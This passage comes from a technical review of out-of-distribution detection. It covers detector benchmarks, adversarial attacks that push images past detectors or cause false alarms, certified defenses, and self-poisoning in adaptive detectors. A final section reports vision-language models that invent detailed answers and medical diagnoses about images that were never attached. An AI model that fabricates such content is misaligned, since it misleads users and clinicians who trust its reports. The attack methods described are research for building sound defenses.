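| ConvNext, pretrained, ViM | 4 | 41.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L, class names only, MCM | 0 | 67.1% |
| BiT-s, Mahalanobis | 0 | 83.5% |
| EfficientNet-B7, noisy student, ViM | 16 | 89.2% |

BiT-s, an ordinary convolutional network trained only on ImageNet, rejected all 6,800 synthetic images with the Mahalanobis method but accepted five out of every six NINCO images. The pretrained ConvNext did much better on NINCO with ViM than with MSP (47.2 percent), yet ViM accepted every black frame. The best detector did well on both synthetic and NINCO images, but success on one does not guarantee success on the other, so a developer has to test for each.

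### Whether detectors measure the right thing

Li and colleagues argue that uncertainty and feature distance are the wrong things to measure. If so, better scores may not be enough to fix these failures. Their analysis of the Mahalanobis method identifies two causes of error. Some invalid images have features that overlap with those of valid images, so no distance in feature space can separate them. In other cases the features do differ, but irrelevant directions obscure the difference. When Li and colleagues used the invalid images to select the most useful directions and dropped the rest, AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. However, the directions that worked best for one collection made detection worse on others, so a developer who does not know which invalid inputs will arrive cannot choose the right directions in advance.

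Detectors based on uncertainty do poorly when valid images are ambiguous, such as the many ImageNet photographs that show several objects. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with invalid images, scores based on logits reached an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Two of their other examples are weaker. They report that such scores are near chance on striped textures, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found that images in the "striped" category often show zebras, which are an ImageNet class. They also report that a language model trained on one collection of sentence pairs, MultiNLI, accepted more than 95 percent of the pairs from another, SNLI. But the task in both is to decide whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral toward another, so the model could answer SNLI pairs correctly. The model also accepted more than 92 percent of the examples from QNLI, a question-answering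 collection, and this result is better evidence for their case.

Their most general argument concerns models that estimate how likely an input is. Suppose a share $\pi$ of inputs is invalid. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{\pi\, p(x \mid \text{OOD}) + (1-\pi)\, p(x \mid \text{ID})}.$$

A model of the training data gives only $p(x \mid \text{ID})$, but the probability that an input is valid also depends on which invalid inputs occur and how often. Li and colleagues illustrate this with inputs that are single numbers. Valid and invalid inputs follow bell curves of the same width, centered on 0 and 2 respectively. A perfect model of the valid inputs gives 2 and −2 the same low likelihood, although −2 is almost certainly valid. Its AUROC as a detector is about 0.86. A model centered far to the left fits the data badly, but it ranks larger numbers as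 less familiar and reaches 0.92, the best possible score for this pair of curves.

Li and colleagues also tested a "none of these" class. They trained a network to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, but it did not reliably put hamsters and mice there, since these animals are more like porcupines.

An indirect measure can still be useful. ASH's 0.96 on far images is a good result whatever it measures, and Li and colleagues accept that such methods sometimes do well on benchmarks. The argument against indirect measures is also weak for blank inputs, because developers know in advance that a camera can fail or a file can arrive empty. They can include such cases in an extra class or catch them with a pixel check.

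Broader training can help detectors with similar images, because a network that has learned more distinctions is more likely to have learned the one that matters. Pretraining more than halved the ViT's errors on NINCO with the Mahalanobis method. Li and colleagues agree that larger models and more data help, but find that progress is slow. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, a linear classifier trained on both valid and invalid images fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on their hardest collection, and detectors that weren't trained on invalid images did worse. Their objection therefore matters most for unforeseen inputs that resemble valid ones.

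Directly teaching a classifier to be uncertain can also make it less accurate. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained this way, with outlier exposure, lost more than 10 percent of its accuracy on altered versions of familiar objects. An ordinary classifier would have labeled some of those images correctly.

### Detection without labels

Because labeling images is expensive, some detectors learn from unlabeled ones. The network trains on a substitute task, such as predicting how far a picture has been rotated, and the detector measures how far a new image's features are from those of the training images. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, proved that this method must fail when the substitute task is unrelated to the labels.

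Their theorem treats an image $x$ as two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The substitute task $y_1$ depends only on $x_1$. Training looks for a representation $z$ that minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = I(x; z) - \beta\, I(z; y_1),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The first term penalizes everything the representation keeps from the image, and the second rewards what helps with the task. Information about $x_2$ adds to the penalty without helping, so the best representation that still supports the task has $I(x_2; z) = 0$. If the labels depend only on $x_2$, the representation contains nothing about them. Yang and colleagues call this label blindness.

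In photographs of faces, $x_1$ might be the person's identity and $x_2$ the expression. A network that learns to tell people apart may ignore expression. Training it only on happy and sad faces does not change this, because those expressions carry no information about identity. A detector built on such a network cannot flag an angry face as new.

Real images rarely divide so neatly, but a little information does not help much. If half of all inputs are invalid, deciding which ones takes one bit of information. Fano's inequality, a standard bound on prediction errors, then requires the error rate $e$ to satisfy

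$$-e \log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e) \ge 1 - I,$$

where $I$ is the number of bits the representation holds about validity. With no information, the error rate is 50 percent. With a tenth of a bit, it is still at least 32 percent.

To test for label blindness, Yang and colleagues randomly held out a quarter of the classes in a dataset as invalid, so that valid and invalid images shared most of their features. They call this adjacent OOD detection. They used datasets of facial expressions, car models and dishes of food, with three random splits of each. The table gives AUROC.

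| Detector | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, trained with labels | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Matching altered copies of an image, Mahalanobis | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Rotation task, nearest neighbors | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Filling in hidden parts of an image | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| CLIPN, best of three scores per dataset | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Most of the label-free detectors performed close to chance. The main exception was the matching task on food, presumably because that task required some features that also distinguish dishes. Detectors that used labels did better, but not well enough for practical use. At the usual threshold, MSP accepted 88 percent of the new facial expressions and 81 percent of the new dishes.

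CLIPN, a detector built on CLIP that needs no training on the dataset itself, beat the labeled classifier on cars and food but did worse on faces. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the captions in its training data, which often name the make and model of a car. The word "angry" also appears in captions for images such as a fist, so it is a poor guide to facial expressions. A vision-language detector can therefore succeed on very similar images when the same distinction appears in its training text.

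The theorem does not show that labels solve the problem in general. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier result that any representation which discards information cannot predict some possible label. A classifier trained with labels can also discard information it doesn't need to tell its own classes apart, as Li and colleagues' cat-dog example suggests.

Label-free detectors still do well on far images. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the matching task gave decent results even with held-out classes, probably because those classes look less alike. Yang and colleagues consider such detectors acceptable when closely similar new classes are unlikely or harmless. For example, no new types can appear if a dataset already includes every Second World War aircraft, and a program that screens for any disease does no harm by treating a new disease as a known one. For other uses, they suggest adding a small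 number of labeled examples, though nobody yet knows how many would be enough.

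## Attack experiments: detectors trained on noise and tested on chosen inputs

The images in those benchmarks came from fixed collections, whereas in attack experiments researchers alter images to get past a detector. Hein and colleagues ran one of the earliest attack experiments alongside their proof that ReLU networks approach full confidence far from their training data. Their experiment also tested an obvious remedy for confidence on noise, which is to train the network on noise.

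### Training on noise

The simpler of their two methods is confidence enhancing data augmentation, or CEDA. Half of every training batch consists of noise images $z$, and the network minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_z\Bigl[\max_k \log p_k(z)\Bigr].$$

The left term is the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. The right term penalizes the highest probability the network gives any class on noise. With ten classes, this term is smallest when each class gets 10 percent.

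Adversarial confidence enhancing training, or ACET, replaces the right term with its worst value near each noise image:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\Bigl[\max_{\lVert u - z\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \max_k \log p_k(u)\Bigr].$$

Here $u$ can be any image in which each pixel value differs from the corresponding value in $z$ by at most $\epsilon$. Hein and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.3, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Each training step uses a gradient search to look for the $u$ that makes the network most confident, then lowers the network's confidence on the image it finds.

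The noise images started as training images with scrambled pixels or as random values, which were then blurred and had their contrast stretched. The table shows average confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10. For "altered noise", a search raised the confidence as far as it could within the same limit of 0.3 as in training, but ran five times as long.

| Images shown | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
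|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Altered noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

CEDA reduced confidence on noise to the lowest possible value, but a search near the same noise images still found images that the network classified with almost full confidence. ACET prevented this. Neither method made much difference on CIFAR-100 photographs, where the three networks accepted 71.5, 72.0 and 71.1 percent at the usual 95 percent threshold.

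But noise training sometimes also lowered confidence on images that were not noise. Confidence on house numbers fell by more than half. For networks trained on house numbers instead, average confidence on classroom photographs fell from 0.722 to 0.364 with CEDA and 0.148 with ACET. On MNIST, CEDA was enough to resist altered noise, with average confidence of 0.102, slightly better than ACET's 0.162. Confidence on handwritten letters, which look much more like digits, fell only from 0.821 to 0.787 with CEDA and 0.752 with ACET.

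So a network that rejects noise won't necessarily reject altered noise or real images. Hein and colleagues observe that confidence was harder to reduce when the new images were similar in structure to the training images. This fits the results for letters and for CIFAR-100, but it would be hard to use it to predict that a CIFAR-10 network would improve on house numbers and not on classrooms. Developers who train a vision-language model to decline when the image is blank likewise need to test it on other invalid images.

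Networks trained on one kind of noise can also be confident on other kinds. On the brightened and clipped noise from Hein and colleagues' scaling test, the ACET network trained on house numbers was more than 95 percent confident on 50.2 percent of the images, compared with 3.4 percent for the ACET network trained on CIFAR-10.

### Attacks in both directions

ACET deals with only one of the two kinds of error an attacker can cause. The attacker can alter an invalid input so that the detector accepts it (a missed detection), or alter a valid input so that the detector rejects it (a false alarm, which leads to a false abstention). Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, illustrate both with a self-driving car. The detector may accept an altered mailbox, which the classifier then calls a stop sign, or it may reject an altered stop sign, so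 that the car fails to stop.

In these experiments, the attacker knows the network's weights and can change each color value by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The attack uses ten gradient steps to push the network's predictions toward an even split across classes on valid images and toward high confidence on invalid ones. The table shows averages over six collections of invalid images for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

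| Detector | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attack | Invalid images accepted under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.92 | 0.10 | 100.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.89 | 0.33 | 89.8% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.99 | 0.25 | 100.0% |
| ALOE | 0.98 | 0.91 | 54.0% |
| ALOE with ODIN | 0.99 | 0.93 | 41.6% |

Outlier exposure had nearly perfect scores before the attack, and a change that nobody could see was enough to reverse its ranking.

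ALOE, the defense that Chen and colleagues propose, trains the classifier on altered versions of both valid and outside images. ODIN, an older scoring method, divides the logits by a large temperature and nudges the image toward higher confidence before scoring it. Combining the two kept the AUROC on CIFAR-10 at 0.93, but the detector still accepted about two in five invalid images at the usual threshold. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 0.67 and the detector accepted 88.5 percent of invalid images. When the attacker could change each pixel value by 4/255, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.79.

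An attacker can also target the classifier instead of the detector, altering a picture of a dog until the network labels it a truck. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a separate problem from attacks on the detector. When Chen and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, their best detector flagged only 8.7 percent of the altered images, at a threshold that flags 5 percent of unaltered valid images. They consider this correct, since the picture still shows a dog, but an overseer receives a wrong label and no warning. The same attack reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 94.1 to 25.4 percent, while the ALOE classifier still got 84.0 percent right.

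### A stronger attack on the same defenses

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, retested ALOE and other defenses with a limit of 8/255, which they argue is still too small to change what an image shows. They trained the defenses against attacks of the same size, then altered only the valid images, only the invalid ones, or both. The table gives AUROC on CIFAR-10, averaged over eight collections of invalid images. Most defenses had several scoring methods, and each row gives the result for one of them.

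| Detector | No attack | Valid altered | Invalid altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| Adversarial training, MSP | 0.735 | 0.462 | 0.442 | 0.174 |
| ALOE, MSP | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| HAT, Mahalanobis | 0.789 | 0.572 | 0.586 | 0.369 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

Adversarial training teaches the classifier on altered valid images, and HAT is a variant that loses less accuracy. ATD is the paper's own method.

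The claim in the paper's summary that almost all earlier defenses do worse than random guessing holds when the attacker alters both kinds of image, where the best earlier defense scored 0.415. When the attacker altered only one kind, some defenses stayed above 0.5, the score for random guessing.

The two-sided attack is much harder to withstand because the attacker can both raise the invalid image's score and lower the valid one's. Suppose a valid image scores 0.8, an invalid one scores 0.5, and an alteration can move either score by 0.2. Raising the invalid score to 0.7 leaves the order unchanged, but also lowering the valid score to 0.6 reverses it. Someone trying to get a forged document past a detector usually controls only the forgery, so the "invalid altered" column is the relevant one for that case. ALOE's 0.538 in that column is still close to guessing.

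Azizmalayeri and colleagues explain why an earlier defense, OSAD, had looked stronger. Its developers had attacked the classifier and then measured how well the detector worked. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeated that test, they got an AUROC of 0.813, but when they attacked the detector's own score on valid images, they got 0.544.

ATD trains a separate network to tell valid inputs from invalid ones. The network works on features from a HAT classifier, which already resist small alterations. It learns from altered valid images, altered outside images and artificial features made by a generator. An attacker who doesn't know ATD's weights can prepare the alterations on another network and hope they also work on ATD. With both kinds of image altered, the most effective of these transferred attacks reduced the AUROC only to 0.865. The 0.693 in the table is for an attacker with full access.

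### Proving a limit on confidence

A failed attack doesn't prove that a detector is safe, because a better attack may succeed. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) measured an AUROC of 0.88 for an ACET network trained on CIFAR-10 when they attacked it with house-number images altered by at most 0.01 per pixel value. Meinke and colleagues later trained another ACET network and measured 0.046 with the same limit. Their larger set of attacks may not explain the whole difference, because they also used a different network and different outside images, and they found that ACET training sometimes produced almost no robustness.

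A certificate avoids this uncertainty by bounding the confidence on every image within a given distance, whatever method an attacker uses. Bitterwolf and colleagues compute the bound with interval bound propagation. Each pixel starts as a range, from $x - \epsilon$ to $x + \epsilon$, and every layer turns the ranges of its inputs into ranges for its outputs:

$$\overline{z}_{\text{new}} = \sigma\bigl(W^{+}\,\overline{z} + W^{-}\,\underline{z} + b\bigr).$$

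Here $\overline{z}$ and $\underline{z}$ are the upper and lower ends, and $W^{+}$ and $W^{-}$ contain the positive and negative weights. The formula for the lower end is the same, with $\overline{z}$ and $\underline{z}$ swapped. For example, a unit with weights 2 and −1 receives pixels of 0.50 and 0.30, each of which can change by up to 0.01 in either direction. Its highest possible value is 2 × 0.51 − 0.29 = 0.73 and its lowest is 2 × 0.49 − 0.31 = 0.67.

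In the last layer, the ranges limit how much any logit can exceed any other. If that difference is at most 1, the confidence of a ten-class network is at most $1/(1 + 9e^{-1})$, or 23 percent. The true maximum may be lower, because the method treats the units in a layer as if they could all reach their extremes at once. This overestimate grows with depth, so the bounds for ordinary deep networks are useless.

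Their training method, GOOD, lowers the computed upper bound on confidence around outside images, so the network learns weights that make the bound tight enough to be useful. They then measure a guaranteed AUROC, which compares each valid image's confidence with the upper bound around each invalid image. These are the results for GOOD's strictest version.

| Trained on | Limit per pixel value | Invalid images | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attack | AUROC, guaranteed |
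|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | Uniform noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Handwritten letters | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| SVHN | 0.03 | CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | Uniform noise | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Like noise training, the guarantees are weak when the invalid images resemble the valid ones. They are nearly perfect for noise and for photographs shown to a house-number classifier. GOOD separates unaltered letters from digits almost perfectly, but its guarantee for letters is close to zero, partly because the limit of 0.3 allows large changes.

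Strict GOOD also made networks trained on CIFAR-10 worse at detecting unaltered CIFAR-100 photographs, lowering the AUROC from 0.84 with ordinary training to 0.70. The outside images used in training included some pictures of CIFAR-10 classes, and forcing low confidence on those pictures also lowered confidence on valid images. A milder version, which enforces the bound only on the easiest 80 percent of outside images, raised the AUROC to 0.86, but the guaranteed AUROC dropped to 0.42. Classification accuracy stayed at 90 percent, the same as an ordinary network of that design, though deeper networks reach 95 percent.

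ProoD removes the limit on depth by certifying only its small second network, which estimates whether an input is familiar. Its CIFAR-10 classifier kept an accuracy of 95.0 percent, and its AUROC on unaltered house numbers was 0.98. When attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.01, the AUROC was guaranteed to be at least 0.53, while an ordinary network's fell to 0.003. For a classifier that sorts full-resolution photographs into nine kinds of animal, the guaranteed AUROC was 0.67 against aircraft and 0.58 against flowers. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, it was never above 0.23.

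A guaranteed AUROC above 0.5 may still give no useful limit on the share of altered images accepted at a fixed threshold, because the least confident valid images determine the threshold. Meinke and colleagues report that no method available to them, including ProoD, could prove a meaningful limit at the 95 percent threshold. An engineer could not use these certificates to meet a safety requirement stated as an FPR95.

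The GOOD and ProoD certificates cover only missed detections, not false alarms caused by altering valid images. They also assume that the attacker starts from a randomly drawn invalid image and stays close to it. Meinke and colleagues note that if the measure took the worst case over all invalid images, it would be near zero as soon as one of them got high confidence. The evolutionary searches for fooling images had no limit on how much they could change an image.

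### Smoothing without retraining

In 2026, researchers were still looking for defenses that work on an existing classifier. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, propose ROSS, which adds random noise to an input 25 times and scores each copy with an ordinary detector. It then takes the median score $m$ and a measure of spread $d$, the median distance of the scores from $m$. The final score is

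$$s = \min(t, m) + \max(0, m - t)\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{d}\right),$$

where $t$ is a threshold that 95 percent of valid inputs reach and $\lambda$ is 0.05. An input below the threshold keeps its median. One above it gets a bonus, which is larger when the copies agree. With $t = 0.6$ and $m = 0.8$, the score is 1.0 if the spread is 0.05 and 1.8 if it is 0.01. The idea is that scores change more erratically around unfamiliar inputs. The bonus applies only above the threshold because some very strange inputs get low scores that hardly vary.

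Stoica and colleagues separately tested attacks that raise scores and attacks that lower them. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, raising the scores of invalid images reduced MSP's AUROC to 0.04. Adding ROSS raised it to 0.53. The best combination reached 0.59 against both kinds of attack, but at the usual threshold it still accepted more than 80 percent of invalid images. An earlier method, PRO, which shifts each input toward a lower score before judging it, reached 0.54 against attacks that lower scores but only 0.20 against attacks that raise them.

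Adding more noise gives more protection but worsens detection when there is no attack. With one of the underlying scores, a noise level of 0.025 gave an AUROC of 0.91 without an attack and 0.19 when the attacker raised the scores of invalid images. At 0.1, the level used for the main results, the figures were 0.85 and 0.54. At 0.25, they were 0.59 and 0.50.

ROSS has no certificate for either type of error, and most of its tests attack the underlying score instead of the final ROSS score. Stoica and colleagues attacked ROSS itself in one setting and found this slightly weaker than attacking the underlying score. But an attacker who knows the whole system can still use the simpler attack, so this result shows only that the attack on ROSS was not the best available. Stoica and colleagues present ROSS as a lightweight first line of defense and accept that retrained detectors may do better against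 strong attacks. ATD's results at 8/255 were much higher, though with different networks and test images.

### Certificates for detectors that keep learning

Some detectors continue to update after deployment by storing the inputs that look most unfamiliar and using them as examples of what to reject. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) shows that this can go wrong without an attacker. If a batch contains only valid inputs, the detector stores the most unusual of them as invalid. Similar valid inputs then look more suspicious, so it stores those too.

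Let $\rho$ be the share of stored examples that are really valid, and suppose the chance that the next stored example is a mistake is $a + b\rho$. When $b$ is below 1, the share settles at

$$\rho^* = \frac{a}{1 - b}.$$

With $a = 0.045$, the share of stored examples that are mistakes settles at 9 percent if $b = 0.5$ and at 90 percent if $b = 0.95$. If $b$ is 1 or more, the store eventually fills with mistakes. Balachandran measured values of $b$ just below 1 in 96 settings with image, text and document data. When invalid inputs were rare and came in bursts, more than 90 percent of the stored examples were mistakes, and the detector's AUROC was on average 0.163 lower than without updates.

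The proposed fix compares each candidate with a reserve of valid examples that incoming data cannot change. Balachandran proves that this breaks the feedback loop, even if an adversary chooses the invalid inputs. In the main tests, mistakes never made up more than 11.1 percent of the store. The protected detector ranks inputs exactly as well as one that never updates, so the method prevents damage but does not improve detection.

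The paper's other certificates limit false alarms. The paper uses "false positive rate" to mean the share of valid inputs flagged, but in FPR95 the term means the share of invalid inputs accepted, so a reader could easily mistake the limit for a guarantee against missed detections. The limit is useful because a threshold set on training data and meant to flag 10 percent of valid inputs flagged 19.4 percent. A method that recalibrates on unlabeled incoming data flagged 4.2 percent on average, but it caught a median of 67 percent of the invalid inputs that a threshold set with correct labels would have caught.

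Balachandran also proves that such a guarantee limits how many invalid inputs a detector can catch without labels. Suppose 1,000 inputs arrive, 50 of them invalid, and the invalid ones look exactly like the most unusual tenth of the valid ones. That tenth contains 95 valid inputs, so 145 inputs look alike. The same 1,000 inputs could also all be valid, if the valid data has drifted, and then a detector that promises at most 10 percent false alarms may flag only 100. It cannot tell the two situations apart, so on average it catches at most 100/145, or 69 percent, of the invalid inputs. For a false-alarm limit $\alpha$ and a share $\pi$ of invalid inputs, the ceiling is

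$$\kappa = \frac{\alpha}{\pi + \alpha(1 - \pi)}.$$

If half of the inputs are invalid, the ceiling is 18 percent.

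## Image-removal experiments: vision-language models that answer without an image

An input can also be invalid without an attacker, for example when an upload fails or a program drops an attachment. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, may then receive a question about a picture without the picture. Asadi and colleagues measured how often such models answer anyway. They also ran the models on standard image benchmarks with every image removed, and the models scored well enough to raise doubt about whether they use the images they do receive.

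### Phantom-0

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images and sent them to the models without any images. The set, called Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including X-rays, tissue slides, license plates, circuit diagrams, paintings and satellite views. The researchers then used GPT-5 to check whether each answer mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of answers that did neither.

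Every model, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had an average mirage rate above 60 percent. A University of Virginia lesson plan on the study lists 90.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81 percent for GPT-5.1. Miah and colleagues found rates of 57 to 75 percent for 14 models in a larger test with blank, noisy and unrelated images.

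The answers were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas license plate and reported 98 people in a crowd. GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle when asked about the same nonexistent slide.

Most mirage rates rose to between 90 and 100 percent when the researchers told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in evaluations. Writing that the message had one attachment also raised the rates sharply. Mirage rates were lower in the companies' chat apps than through their programming interfaces, but that difference disappeared once the message mentioned an attachment. A false attachment count makes the test harder, but ordinary software could produce one when a file fails to load.

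An instruction about evidence can sometimes help. Ahmed and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on questions paired with a black or wrong image. Telling it to rely on evidence lowered its mirage rate from 44.7 to 31.2 percent, while telling it to answer directly raised the rate to 89.9 percent.

The judge probably did not cause these high rates. Ahmed and colleagues gave the same judging instructions to another model, GPT-4o-mini, and compared its verdicts with human labels. The two agreed well on answers about blank images. GPT-4o-mini counted too many mirages in answers about wrong images, but Phantom-0 has no wrong images.

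### Invented diagnoses

The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe a medical image and give a final diagnosis, again without attaching an image. They requested this for a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide, repeating each request 200 times and changing only the random seed. "Normal" and answers without a diagnosis were among the most common outcomes, but diagnoses of disease were more common in total. Frequent diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

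This test covered a single model, and the prompt falsely stated that there was one attachment. Invented findings can also be reassuring. When GPT-5 received a Phantom-0 question about a chest X-ray, it wrote a structured report and described no acute abnormality. A doctor who relied on that report could miss a disease.

### Benchmark scores without images

Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six image and video benchmarks, with and without the visual input. Without it, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their normal accuracy on average. The share ranged from 60 to 99 percent across benchmarks and was highest on medical ones.

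The table covers three of the models on three of the benchmarks, using counts from the paper. MicroVQA has questions about microscope images, MedXpertQA-MM has expert-level medical questions, and MMMU-Pro covers 30 academic subjects.

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% |
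| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% |

The paper states that in every case, the accuracy without images was larger than the accuracy gained by adding them. By these counts, that is not true for Gemini 3 Pro on the two medical and biological benchmarks. On MicroVQA, for instance, it scored 32.1 percent without images and gained 36.7 points with them.

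The share of accuracy that models keep without images also includes lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scores 70 percent with images and flips a coin without them keeps 71 percent of its accuracy. MicroVQA questions have up to five options, so guessing gets about 20 percent. GPT-5.1 scored 41.5 points above that baseline with images and 23.8 points above it without them, so it kept 57 percent. The multiple-choice prompts also all but required guessing, because they told the models that they must select exactly one answer.

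Even so, all nine scores without images are well above chance. MMMU-Pro excludes questions that text-only models could answer, yet the models still got nearly half of its questions right without images. Earlier exposure to the benchmarks may explain some of this. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher without images on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that it had learned patterns specific to those benchmarks.

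To test how well a model could do using such patterns alone, the researchers took a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, small by current standards, and fine-tuned it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a very large chest X-ray benchmark. On a private test set, it beat all the frontier models and outscored radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the questions in its original training.

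The result shows that ReXVQA's questions and answer options contain enough clues for a model to get a top score without an X-ray. It is much weaker evidence of how the model compares with radiologists, because the model, unlike them, had trained on 100,000 questions from the same source. The model's written explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones, so a reviewer could not rely on them to tell whether a model had been given the X-ray.

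### Being told to guess

Benchmark makers often look for questions that don't need the image by removing it and asking a model to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this method misses some of those questions. They tested GPT-5.1 without the images, with and without a sentence telling it that the image had been removed and that it should make its best guess. Accuracy was lower with the sentence on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it was lower in 23 of the 30 subjects, higher in 5 and unchanged in 2.

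They suggest that the model works in two ways. When told to guess, it cautiously uses obvious clues, but when it answers as if an image were present, it also uses patterns that people would not notice. A simpler explanation may be that the prompt itself lowered accuracy. The added sentence contradicted earlier instructions to answer from the provided image, and the model also had to give a reason for its choice. Either change could have this effect. Whatever the explanation, benchmark makers should also test models with the image removed without comment, because the guessing prompt makes a benchmark look less dependent on text than it is.

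### Why training allows it

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way these models learn. In training, the model sees an image $V$, a question $Q$ and a correct answer $A$. It minimizes the usual loss, the average of $-\log p(A \mid Q, V)$. The best possible model that uses the image has a loss of $H(A \mid Q, V)$, the uncertainty that remains about the answer once both the question and the image are known. The best model that ignores the image has a loss of $H(A \mid Q)$. The difference is

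$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q),$$

which is the information the image adds once the question is known. If the question already gives away most of the answer, ignoring the image costs very little.

Suppose every training question is "Is there a fracture?" and the X-ray always settles it. A model that reads the X-ray perfectly has a loss of zero. If 90 percent of the correct answers are "no", a model that never looks does best by giving "no" a probability of 0.9 every time. Its loss is 0.15 bits when the answer is "no" and 3.32 bits when it is "yes", an average of 0.47 bits.

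| Share of "no" answers | Cost of ignoring the X-ray |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | 0.08 bits |

In the last case, the model that ignores the image is almost optimal by the training measure, but if it always gives the more likely answer, it misses every fracture.

Ignoring the X-ray still increases the loss in all three cases, so a model that reads it remains better. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that their result shows only that the loss does little to prevent a model from ignoring images, not that training produces such a model. They suspect that the language part's long head start matters. It already predicts many answers well from text, which leaves little error for the image part to learn from.

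*UniMod* (2026) reports that when a standard model was fine-tuned to diagnose disease from images and text, its combined loss fell to 0.026, while its loss for predictions from the image alone stayed at 0.774. Learning was nearly complete by the combined measure, but the model still diagnosed poorly from the image alone. Removing either the image or the text made the model much worse, so it still used images to some extent.

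A second gap in training arises when every example has a relevant image, because the loss then never measures how the model answers without one. If two models behaved identically on relevant images, but one declined to answer when the image was missing and the other described an invented one, training would not favor either.

Ahmed and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on valid images only. Its accuracy on valid images rose from 49.0 to 56.2 percent, but its mirage rate on invalid images rose from 44.7 to 96.4 percent, and on black images it reached 100 percent. Adding invalid images to the training data, with refusals as the correct answers, greatly reduced the mirage rate. Before fine-tuning, the model had avoided a mirage on about 28 percent of black images, so its original training must have taught it to decline in some cases, at least indirectly.

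The loss explains why nothing stops the model from answering, but it doesn't determine the answer. For that, Ahmed and colleagues add an assumption, which they did not test directly, that the model behaves as if it filled in a likely image:

$$p(a \mid q, \varnothing) = \int p(a \mid q, v)\, \hat{p}(v \mid q)\, dv.$$

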